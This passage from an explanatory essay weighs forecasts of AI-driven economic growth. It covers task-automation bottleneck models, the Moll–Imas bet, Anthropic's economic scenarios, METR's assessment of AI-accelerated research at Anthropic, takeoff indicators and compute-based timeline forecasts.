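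Combining this with productivity data, Jones and Tonetti find that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. They calculate that if machines had improved just as fast but taken on no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity (the growth that extra labour and capital don't explain) would not have happened. Better machines raised productivity mainly because they kept taking over work that people had done.

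The 87 percent figure is sensitive to ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation. If ChatGPT overstated that pace by a factor of two, the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. A summary of Jones and Tonetti's February talk put automation's share of past growth at around half.

Their evidence on computers is simpler. The share of business income that goes to computers rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power grew enormously. This matches the pattern in the table above and suggests an elasticity below 1. The figures come from a 2024 release, so they exclude the years with the most AI investment.

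### What their simulations give

Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures in which automation helps produce ideas and ideas lead to more automation. In one, machines throughout the economy keep improving at the historical pace, and growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be without the acceleration.

In the faster simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and is close to 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. These dates may be too early, because the simulation starts with growth at 4.2 percent, about twice the rate in the slower one.

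Long-run growth depends on whether machines can learn the last few tasks. If people must always do 3 percent of all tasks, growth eventually falls towards 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. If machines can learn every task, growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti therefore predict that explosive growth will be delayed, and that it will be permanently prevented only if some tasks always require people.

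Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) calls the paper a good illustration of the divide between the two camps, since economists treat weak links as a serious constraint and AI researchers mostly don't. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in the paper's fastest scenario, though the paper's March 2026 version puts it at just under 10 percent. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, believing that automation will happen earlier than Jones allows.

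### Outrunning the bottlenecks

A bottleneck limits how much the economy can produce while people still do a given set of tasks. Growth depends on how quickly that set shrinks. If machines do their own tasks at almost no cost and displaced workers move smoothly to the remaining ones, output is proportional to

(1 / h)^(1 / (1 − σ))

where h is the share of tasks that people still do and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table shows how much of the remaining human work machines must take over each year to sustain a given growth rate, if people get no better at their jobs.

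| Growth a year | Remaining human tasks automated each year, σ = 0.3 | The same, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 percent | 1.7 percent | 1.2 percent |
| 5 percent | 3.4 percent | 2.4 percent |
| 10 percent | 6.5 percent | 4.7 percent |
| 15 percent | 9.3 percent | 6.7 percent |
| 30 percent | 16.8 percent | 12.3 percent |

With an elasticity of 0.3, the historical automation pace of 1.7 percent produces growth close to the historical US rate. Growth of 15 percent requires more than five times that pace. Ten years at the faster pace would reduce the human share of tasks from 19 percent to about 7 percent.

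Davidson, Halperin and colleagues argue that AI could overcome bottlenecks in this way. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in the *GATE* model can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, but growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent. Growth near 20 percent is compatible with a bottleneck because automating 30 percent of tasks could roughly double output, even if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is only 0.5. If output doubled over four years, it would grow 19 percent a year, but that growth would end if automation stalled at 30 percent of tasks.

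So the dispute is largely about speed. The historical record is little guide to how fast AI can automate work, because no earlier machine could do most office work. But it gives some reason to expect the last tasks to be slow to automate, since difficulty is probably why people still do them.

### The case for 4 to 5 percent

In September 2026, the economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas made the most detailed public case for moderate growth, in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* They accept that AI's abilities are exploding and that standard growth theory allows economic growth to explode too, but they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline, which they offer as a reference point rather than a forecast.

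They advise people to estimate how much richer the country will be in 15 years, then work out the annual growth rate that implies. Doubling income in 15 years takes growth of only 4.7 percent a year. If growth stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, it would have to average 6.1 percent for the remaining ten. Growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, the figure Moll and Imas attribute to Amodei, would make the country about four to eight times as rich in 15 years.

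This is a useful check on careless claims, but it isn't evidence against well-reasoned ones. An eightfold rise sounds absurd partly because nobody in a rich country has lived through one. Their baseline is close to what some economists expected a few years ago. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) includes two estimates from 2023, an extra 1.5 percentage points a year from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 from Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek. Added to ordinary growth of 2 percent, these give 3.5 and 4.8 percent.

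### Testing the five assumptions

According to Moll and Imas, double-digit growth requires five things at once:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI produces.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
- Technology improves explosively because AI does the research.

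Adoption is the most immediate obstacle. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, said at Harvard in September that the range of tasks AI can complete alone doubles every four to seven months. But companies first have to reorganize their data and give the AI the background it needs, and many are still paying for experiments. *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*, 赵's Chinese report of the event, also gives McCrory's estimate that today's models, as people now use them, could raise productivity growth by 1.8 points a year. Added to the Congressional Budget Office's long-run forecast of 1.7 percent, that would bring growth to 3.5 percent, much closer to Moll and Imas than to Amodei. Better AI could do the reorganizing itself, but it would still need permission from managers and regulators.

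The assumption about spending restates the bottleneck argument. Moll and Imas list messy jobs, services people want from other people, and scarce physical inputs. Jones and Tonetti's examples include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. However, their list contains only tasks that already existed in 1950. If AI makes new products that people want badly enough, spending on AI's side of the economy could stay high. Computers also brought many new products, but computers' share of income still fell.

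The objection that automation would leave too few buyers is weaker than it sounds. In Anthropic's most extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030, but the economy grows so much that total wages are about $20 trillion, the same as without AI. Workers as a group could therefore buy as much as they would without AI, although many would have no job. The additional demand has to come from owners of capital, who could consume more or pay for more chips and factories. They will keep investing only while they expect a good return. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) warns that productivity may have to nearly triple to justify a $1 trillion investment in AI, so investment could collapse before much work is automated.

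Cyberattacks do more damage when tasks depend on each other. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, because breaking one link can do great damage. If a sector accounts for 2 percent of spending and has an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited output from it would make the economy 2 percent richer, while an attack that stopped 90 percent of its output would make the economy 15 percent poorer. One such attack could wipe out a year of 15 percent growth, but it wouldn't stop growth in later years unless attacks continued or deterred firms from using AI.

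Moll and Imas are right that each of the five assumptions would help, but at least one of them, the assumption about research, is not strictly necessary for several years of fast growth. Automating production can push growth above 10 percent almost by itself, as it does in Anthropic's extreme scenario.

### The bet against 15 percent

Moll backed his view in the bet on US output per person mentioned earlier. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho win if growth from the previous peak stays below 15 percent in every year through 2033. They staked $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen.

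At odds of four to one, neither side would expect to gain if the chance of fast growth were 20 percent. Moll and Ho presumably think the chance is lower, and their opponents think it is higher. The five assumptions are not independent, since AI good enough to automate the economy would probably also be good at research. If they were independent, each would need a chance of about 72 percent for all five to hold with a probability of 20 percent.

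The bet also tests a narrower claim than the essay makes. If output per person grew 12 percent a year until 2033, Moll would win his $10,000 even though the essay would be badly wrong. Even Anthropic's extreme scenario might fall just short of the bet's threshold in 2030, because total growth of 15 percent is only 14.4 percent per person if the population grows 0.5 percent.

### From Acemoglu's estimate to Anthropic's scenarios

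In 2024 Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on productivity by multiplying four numbers: the share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect, the share of those that would be profitable to automate, the average cost saving, and labour's share of the value produced. He got a gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows how two later teams used similar formulas with different inputs. The table gives Anthropic's cost savings as ordinary percentages, where Korinek and colleagues use logarithms.

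| | Tasks AI can affect | Share of them automated | Cost saving | Productivity gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20 percent | 23 percent | 27 percent | 0.07 points |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60 percent | 50 percent | 40 percent | 0.68 points |
| Anthropic, modest | 20 percent | 20 percent | 26 percent | 0.12 points |
| Anthropic, substantial | 30 percent | 40 percent | 36 percent | 0.51 points |
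| Anthropic, extreme | 50 percent | 60 percent | 55 percent | 2.10 points |

Three inputs together explain the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's. Aghion and Bunel's values are 3, 2.2 and 1.5 times as high, which multiply to a tenfold difference. The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate, but its gain comes over six years instead of ten.

Acemoglu's estimate is out of date as a description of what AI can do. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, note that low estimates like this one cover only models of roughly GPT-4's generation. AI has since begun to write most of the code at leading companies and to prove famous conjectures. McCrory's 1.8 points is about 25 times Acemoglu's annual figure, though McCrory's figure measures output per worker, which also rises when workers get more equipment. As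 late as October 2025, Harford, in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, cited Acemoglu as expecting about 0.1 points a year. Acemoglu's formula can also describe only a one-time gain, not an acceleration. Even if AI did every task for free, that gain would be at most 60 percent, because labour receives about 60 percent of income.

Anthropic's full model adds investment, unemployment and some feedback from research. The figures below come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) and a Chinese news report, *程序员转行电工？* (葛, 2026).

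| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks for which people use AI | 4 percent | 12 percent | Nearly a third |
| US output, compared with no AI | 1.6 percent higher | 8.3 percent higher | 32 percent higher |
| Unemployment | Little changed | 4.6 percent | Nearly 12 percent |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4 percent | 56.1 percent | 45.2 percent |

In the substantial scenario in Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but companies don't yet use it for all the work it can do. Growth doubles, which is close to Moll and Imas's baseline. Growth in Amodei's range would require something close to the extreme scenario, in which growth doesn't reach 15 percent until the end of the period.

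In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent with an elasticity of 0.5 and, as 葛 notes, without any robots doing physical work, so bottlenecks in nursing and building don't rule out a few years of double-digit growth. But if a third of the economy's work became free and nothing more followed, the formula above would cap output at 2.25 times its starting level. An economy already 32 percent larger, growing at 15 percent instead of 2, would reach that cap in a little over four years.

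### Energy, factories and time

Growth that lasts longer needs physical inputs such as energy. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) reports that Texas expects its annual electricity demand to more than double between 2025 and 2035, after almost two decades in which US demand barely grew. Doubling in ten years means growing about 7 percent a year. An economy that grew 15 percent a year for a decade would produce four times as much, and would need 3.3 times as much energy even if the energy used per dollar of output fell 2 percent a year. The growth Texas forecasts would not be enough, and the article questions whether such forecasts are reliable.

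Growth in software and advice may need much less energy per dollar than growth in steel. O'Neill and colleagues doubt that efficiency will help much overall, because people respond to more efficient factories by producing and consuming more. They are concerned about environmental damage, which would slow growth only if it reduced output or if governments capped resource use, as O'Neill and colleagues recommend.

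Factories take time to build as well. Suppose a complete set of robots, power plants and factories takes two years to build another set like itself. The stock of machines can then grow at most 41 percent a year, which is still explosive. If the slowest essential part takes ten years, the limit is 7 percent. Companies can start several projects at once, but somebody has to produce the materials for all of them, and some tests can't go faster, such as a medical trial that has to follow patients for five years.

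Robots could relieve many of these limits by building around the clock and doing the manual work that AI alone can't. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* notes that the cost of robot hardware is unclear and that rising demand could push up the price of chips, though better technology would probably push it down again. Jones accepts, in the journal version of his essay, that faster growth is distinctly possible if AI and advanced robots could do every human task. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* cites many cases of double-digit growth in economies that were catching up with richer ones. These cases show that construction can keep up with 10 percent growth, but not that the whole world could manage it at once, because those countries could buy machines abroad.

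### Evidence that would separate the sides

In the early years, total growth is a poor test of whether growth will explode or fade. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, the two paths look the same for 75 years. The pace of automation would be more informative. If machines take over about 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, automation is continuing at its historical pace, whereas 7 to 9 percent would support Amodei's range. Measuring this properly would take surveys of what workers and machines do, instead of ChatGPT's estimates.

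Changes in spending could show how strong the bottlenecks are. If the price of an AI service falls by 90 percent and the elasticity is 0.5, people use about three times as much and spend 68 percent less on it. At an elasticity of 1.5, they use about 32 times as much and spend about three times as much. Researchers would have to track spending on the same service over time, because total spending on AI also rises when AI takes on a new task.

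Growth also depends on whether displaced workers find new work, which in the first example made the difference between doubling output and quadrupling it. If programmers who lose their jobs quickly find work as electricians and nurses, the bottlenecks will ease even without robots. If they stay unemployed, output will be closer to the lower figure. The best evidence that growth will last beyond the first few years would be a fall in the time it takes to build a power plant or a robot factory, because AI can become much more capable without speeding up either.

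## Check the data for signs of acceleration

If AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, the evidence should appear first inside the companies that build it, because they use their best models before anyone else can. Economic statistics would show it later, if at all.

### Anthropic's pace since October 2025

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, staff from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, worked at Anthropic to find out whether AI was accelerating research there. They published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores,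 computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

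The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic may also have been partly catching up, which would raise its own pace without raising the pace of the field.

Whether the data show acceleration depends largely on models that the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that the public models alone fit a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no other change of pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also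 fits quite well. Whether there was only a jump matters because a jump may come from one unusually large model, and later models might not repeat it.

METR guesses that AI itself causes about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

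Outsiders can check little of this. They can look at the benchmark scores behind the 1.9 figure, but they cannot verify the 80 percent figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. METR discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Even those who saw this evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

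Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, if AI is a plausible cause. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR also read a confidential version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate of the acceleration just below a factor of 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

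METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, although it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed so far.

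### A faster pace and a rising pace

METR's figure compares the average speed of progress in two periods. An intelligence explosion requires the speed to keep rising, which a comparison of two periods can't show. If Anthropic's score rose 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year afterwards, it could rise by 29 or 55 points the next year, and either would fit the data so far.

Epoch AI found a similar, earlier change. The best score on its index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. AI did little AI research then, so the pace of progress can nearly double for other reasons. But METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so the recent speed-up comes on top of the earlier one.

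In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI ability and found it in three. Several curves fitted the data, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. An index of ability also has no natural unit. If a score rises by 10 points one year and 20 the next, the rate of progress has doubled only if every point represents the same amount of improvement, which depends partly on the statistical model that produced the scores.

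### How much research is in a line of code

Anthropic's code output has grown far faster than its models' benchmark scores. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Infobae, citing an October securities filing, reported that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024, and that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code in September. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, but that estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

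Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated what the eightfold rise implies for researcher uplift, which is how many times as much a researcher gets done with AI as without it. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. If code and other work combine with an elasticity of substitution of 1, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

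The elasticity makes little difference to the uplift. If it is 0.5, researchers with AI spend most of their time on other work, so they must have written code 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much. The time this saves gives an uplift of 2.75. If it is 2, they spend 83 percent of their time coding, write less than five times as fast, and have an uplift of 2.9.

This stability is a coincidence. It occurs when code output rises by a factor of about 7.4 (e²), where the effect of the elasticity almost cancels out. The table also applies Kwa's formulas to the later figure.

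| Elasticity between code and other work | Uplift if code rises 8-fold | Uplift if code rises 45-fold | Time then spent coding, 45-fold case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 3.7 | 4 percent |
| 1 | 2.8 | 6.7 | 50 percent |
| 2 | 2.9 | 12.2 | 96 percent |

The 45-fold rise is less informative about research than the eightfold one, unless Anthropic also publishes how its engineers spend their time.

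Lines of code can mislead in other ways. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as wordy as before, its real output rose only about 4.4-fold, and the uplift falls to about 2. People also use AI to write things they would never have written by hand, such as a web page that shows a project's progress. AI probably speeds up routine code more than code where mistakes have serious consequences, which alone would reduce the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. Kwa's estimate is about 2.5, though he notes that others at METR disagree.

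### From researchers to progress

If researchers do 2.5 times as much work, AI improves less than 2.5 times as fast, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With computing power unchanged, a labour uplift of 2.8 makes research 1.8 times as fast, and an uplift of 3.5 doubles its pace.

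In an internal survey in March 2026, Anthropic's staff gave a higher median estimate, the fourfold gain mentioned earlier. By Greenblatt's formula, that would have more than doubled the pace of research, but in April Anthropic described the acceleration as well short of a doubling. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a demanding interpretation of the claim, in which AI is as useful as letting every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passes, including in meetings. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that AI was this useful.

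There are good reasons to distrust such surveys. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's survey from earlier that year for its small sample, wording and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

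METR tried to measure the effect again with newer tools from August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who stayed were probably the ones AI helped least, so the experiment would understate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. The researchers believe that AI sped developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but they consider their data very weak evidence of how much.

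Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from METR's doubled progress to the uplift it would require.

1. AI improves through better algorithms and through more training compute. If algorithms used to supply half of the progress and compute still grows as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses two to three times.
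2. New algorithms take both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments don't increase, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, which is 4 to 9.
3. Ideas get harder to find, and faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner. After several months at the higher pace, the uplift may need to be about 10.

Informal reports from Anthropic staff put it at about 12. The agreement is striking, but one estimate rests on a chain of rough assumptions and the other on the kind of self-report that METR found unreliable. Kwa's lower number describes the second quarter, before the latest models, so it doesn't directly contradict an estimate of about 12.

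Anthropic may also have increased its experiments, which would weaken the second step. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power. Under Greenblatt's formula, a labour uplift of 3 would be enough for algorithms to improve three times as fast if computing power for experiments also grew to three times its earlier trend. Without the extra computing power, the uplift would have to be more than 7. Tadepalli calculates that if both inputs grew this way, AI's share of the acceleration would fall from METR's 80 percent to below half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't answer this, because a company can expand its experiments without making its final training runs grow any faster. But if Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had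 made researchers more productive, AI is still an indirect cause of the acceleration from those chips.

The dispute affects what the speed-up implies about an intelligence explosion. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers the speed-up strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. He argues that extra labour has roughly doubled the pace of research, which rules out the strictest views of compute bottlenecks, such as an elasticity low enough to cap the speed-up at twofold. That inference is weaker if Tadepalli is right, because those caps apply to a fixed supply of chips. Davidson adds that the speed-up is still some evidence even if AI did not do the extra research, because the same amount of research must then have produced more progress than expected, which would also strengthen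 the feedback.

### When the tests become too easy

METR's best-known measure, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, is also becoming less precise. METR recently reported that the abilities AI needs for research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* describes an extremely wide range of estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, largely because METR struggles to find hard enough tasks.

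If a model solves 90 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of ten-hour tasks, the task length at which it succeeds half the time is between two and ten hours, and METR can estimate it fairly well. If the model solves 80 percent of even the longest tasks, that length is beyond the range of the test. METR then has to extrapolate, and one more success or failure among the few long tasks can change the estimate a lot. Because the estimate could be too high or too low, a series of them could hide an acceleration or falsely suggest one.

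### Nordhaus's six tests

In the final version of his paper, published in 2021, the economist Nordhaus proposed six tests for whether the economy was approaching a singularity, and concluded that it "is not near". AI has changed a great deal since then, so the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Takeoff Tracker* now follows a set of indicators month by month, including three of Nordhaus's tests.

| Nordhaus's test | In the tracker? |
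|---|---|
| Machines can readily replace labour (an elasticity of substitution above 1) | No; prompt and consistent estimates are hard to obtain |
| Productivity growth rises | Yes |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Yes |
| Capital rises relative to output, at an increasing pace | No; the ratio could later fall, as each machine produces more |
| Information capital makes up a rising share of capital | Yes |
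| Official accounts miss a rising amount of productivity growth | Not yet; nobody publishes regular estimates |

The tracker adds signs such as output growth, energy use and interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so interest rates would have to rise to persuade them to. Another added sign is the share of each dollar of spending that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, counted across the whole supply chain. If that share reached 100 percent for electronics, machines would be making electronics, and the parts and machines needed for them, without human labour.

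### Twelve indicators

For each indicator, the Stanford team fits a trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019, allowing for fluctuations that carry over from one period to the next. It then simulates thousands of possible later paths around the trend's 2010 level and checks where the actual one-year average falls among them. A value in the top 5 percent counts as strong evidence of takeoff, one in the next 15 percent as mild evidence, one in the bottom 20 percent as contradictory evidence, and any other value as neutral.

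With these cut-offs, one can calculate how many readings of each kind to expect by chance if all the indicators still varied around their 2010 levels.

| Evidence | Readings in June 2026 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets | 0.6 |
| Mild | Information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation | 1.8 |
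| Neutral | Growth of output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy use; real interest rates; two measures of capital's share along supply chains | 7.2 |
| Contradictory | None | 2.4 |

The readings lean towards takeoff, but the two rated as strong evidence are weaker than that rating suggests. Both indicators were rising long before modern AI, and the tracker compares them with 2010, so an old trend will eventually count as strong evidence just by continuing. The Stanford team chose this design because it considers the persistence of such trends informative. Several indicators also measure related things and tend to move together. The team sees "no decisive evidence of takeoff at present", and the measures that would define an economic singularity, growth in output and productivity, are all neutral.

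### The third quarter of 2026

More recent US figures are mixed. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, or about 1.1 percent over the three months, according to the revised official estimate that Axios reported on 25 November. Part of the upward revision came from business investment in AI, which counts as output before it makes anyone more productive.

Output per hour worked would show whether AI is doing more of the economy's work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that it was 2.1 percent higher in nonfarm businesses than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the previous two years.

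The International Business Times reported that workers' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, and that 2026 may become the first year since records began in 1929 in which their share is below half. This agrees with the tracker's strong reading for capital. But labour's share can fall for many reasons, and if machines were rapidly replacing workers, output per hour should also be accelerating.

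### How much data it takes to see acceleration

Suppose US growth averages 2 percent and varies from year to year by about 2 percentage points either way. If the average rose to 3 percent, it would take over 40 years of data to distinguish the two averages with a 5 percent risk of error in each direction. A rise to 4.5 percent, in the middle of Moll and Imas's baseline, would take about seven years to detect. Growth of 10 percent would stand out within a year. Official statistics can therefore quickly rule out an explosion that is well under way, but they can't show whether a modest one has begun.

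Li and colleagues study the same problem for AI research. In their model, improvements arrive at random moments, and each raises capability by the same percentage. If growth is steady, the average wait for the next one never changes. If it is explosive, every improvement shortens the next wait by a constant fraction. To tell these apart, an observer needs to see about

n = (12 × z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

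improvements. Here z is 1.645 for a 5 percent risk of error, and ℓ is the amount by which each improvement raises the logarithm of the rate at which new ones arrive. The number of improvements grows more slowly than one might expect as ℓ shrinks, because later waits differ more and more from the steady case.

The table applies the formula to their illustrative values, with returns to software of 1.39 and an initial growth rate that would double capability in about 4.5 months. The figures are approximate averages.

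| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Capability by then | Time taken | Time left until infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 130 | 4 times | 7 months | 10 months |
| 5 percent | 45 | 9 times | 10 months | 7 months |
| 10 percent | 29 | 15 times | 11 months | 6 months |

If progress comes in large steps, the observer has fewer events to count and detects the acceleration later. Even then, the date of the explosion remains uncertain. If each step is a 10 percent improvement, the typical error in the estimated date is about 14 percent of the time remaining, however close the explosion is. That is more than two months when 17 months remain, and more than two days when 17 days remain.

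Unlike any real observer, this one knows the starting pace and the exact size of the possible acceleration, and sees every improvement when it happens. Real observers see manuscripts, model releases and incomplete checks. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an AI model, grouped into 372 families of related results, and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. Counting any of these as separate "improvements" would be arbitrary. OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, but this measures how long the agents ran, not how much research they did.

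A total can also accelerate when none of its parts does. The revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold early in 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. But OpenAI had been growing steadily at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic at tenfold, and the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. This kind of acceleration ends once the faster-growing company makes up most of the total. More recently, OpenAI's revenue barely changed for two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report in late November.

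### Why both sets of data can be right

Anthropic's models can improve twice as fast while the economy grows as usual, because the two measurements cover different things at different times. METR measured how well models performed well-specified tasks, and it included models that nobody outside Anthropic could buy. Productivity statistics record what happens after businesses have bought a model, reorganized their work around it and found the tasks it can't do. The faster pace at Anthropic had lasted only a year when METR measured it, and the Stanford readings are several months older.

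AI also starts as a very small part of the economy. Suppose that AI sales equal 0.1 percent of output, grow fivefold a year and replace no other sales. AI then adds 0.4 percentage points to growth in the first year, 2 in the second and 10 in the third. The first year's gain would be too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in growth, and the second year's could be mistaken for a normal good year.

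The economic data show heavy spending to build AI, which comes before wider use. There is mild evidence of takeoff in information equipment, software and electricity generation, and investment in AI helped raise growth in the third quarter. But AI has not yet noticeably raised output per hour of work.

If the laboratories keep up the faster pace and businesses adopt the results, output per hour should be the next figure to grow faster. If it still grows about 2 percent a year after several years of both, slow adoption will no longer be a good explanation. More likely, bottlenecks will be limiting growth or benchmarks will be overstating how useful the models are.

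## Judge forecasts built on models

A model that forecasts superintelligence needs something to measure, a level of that measure at which AI reaches a milestone, and a rate of progress towards that level. Together, these give a date. Forecasters can usually take the rate from data, but they have to guess the level, because nobody knows in advance what level the milestone requires. Before arguing about the date, it helps to find out which assumption affects it most.

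### Biological anchors

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how early forecasters used the human brain to estimate the computing power needed for human-level AI. In 1988 Hans Moravec compared the speed of computers with the number of operations a brain performs each second and predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method around 2000 and predicted it for the late 2020s.

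Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, known as "biological anchors", estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI comparable to a brain. Her model has three parts.

- The number of operations that training would take with the algorithms of 2020. Cotra gave this as a wide range, with some chance that no amount would be enough.
- Better algorithms, which cut the requirement by a steady percentage each year.
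- Bigger training runs, as chips get cheaper and companies spend more.

Human-level AI arrives when the largest training run meets the falling requirement. Cotra's median was 2050.

The estimate of how much computation training will require is the weakest part of these forecasts. In 2020, nobody could rule out a requirement of 10^31 operations or one of 10^36. Training GPT-3 that year took about 3 × 10^23. If better algorithms and bigger runs together made training ten times as effective each year, it would take 7.5 years to reach the lower requirement and 12.5 to reach the higher one. If training became only five times as effective each year, it would take 11 and 18 years.

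### Davidson's compute-centred model

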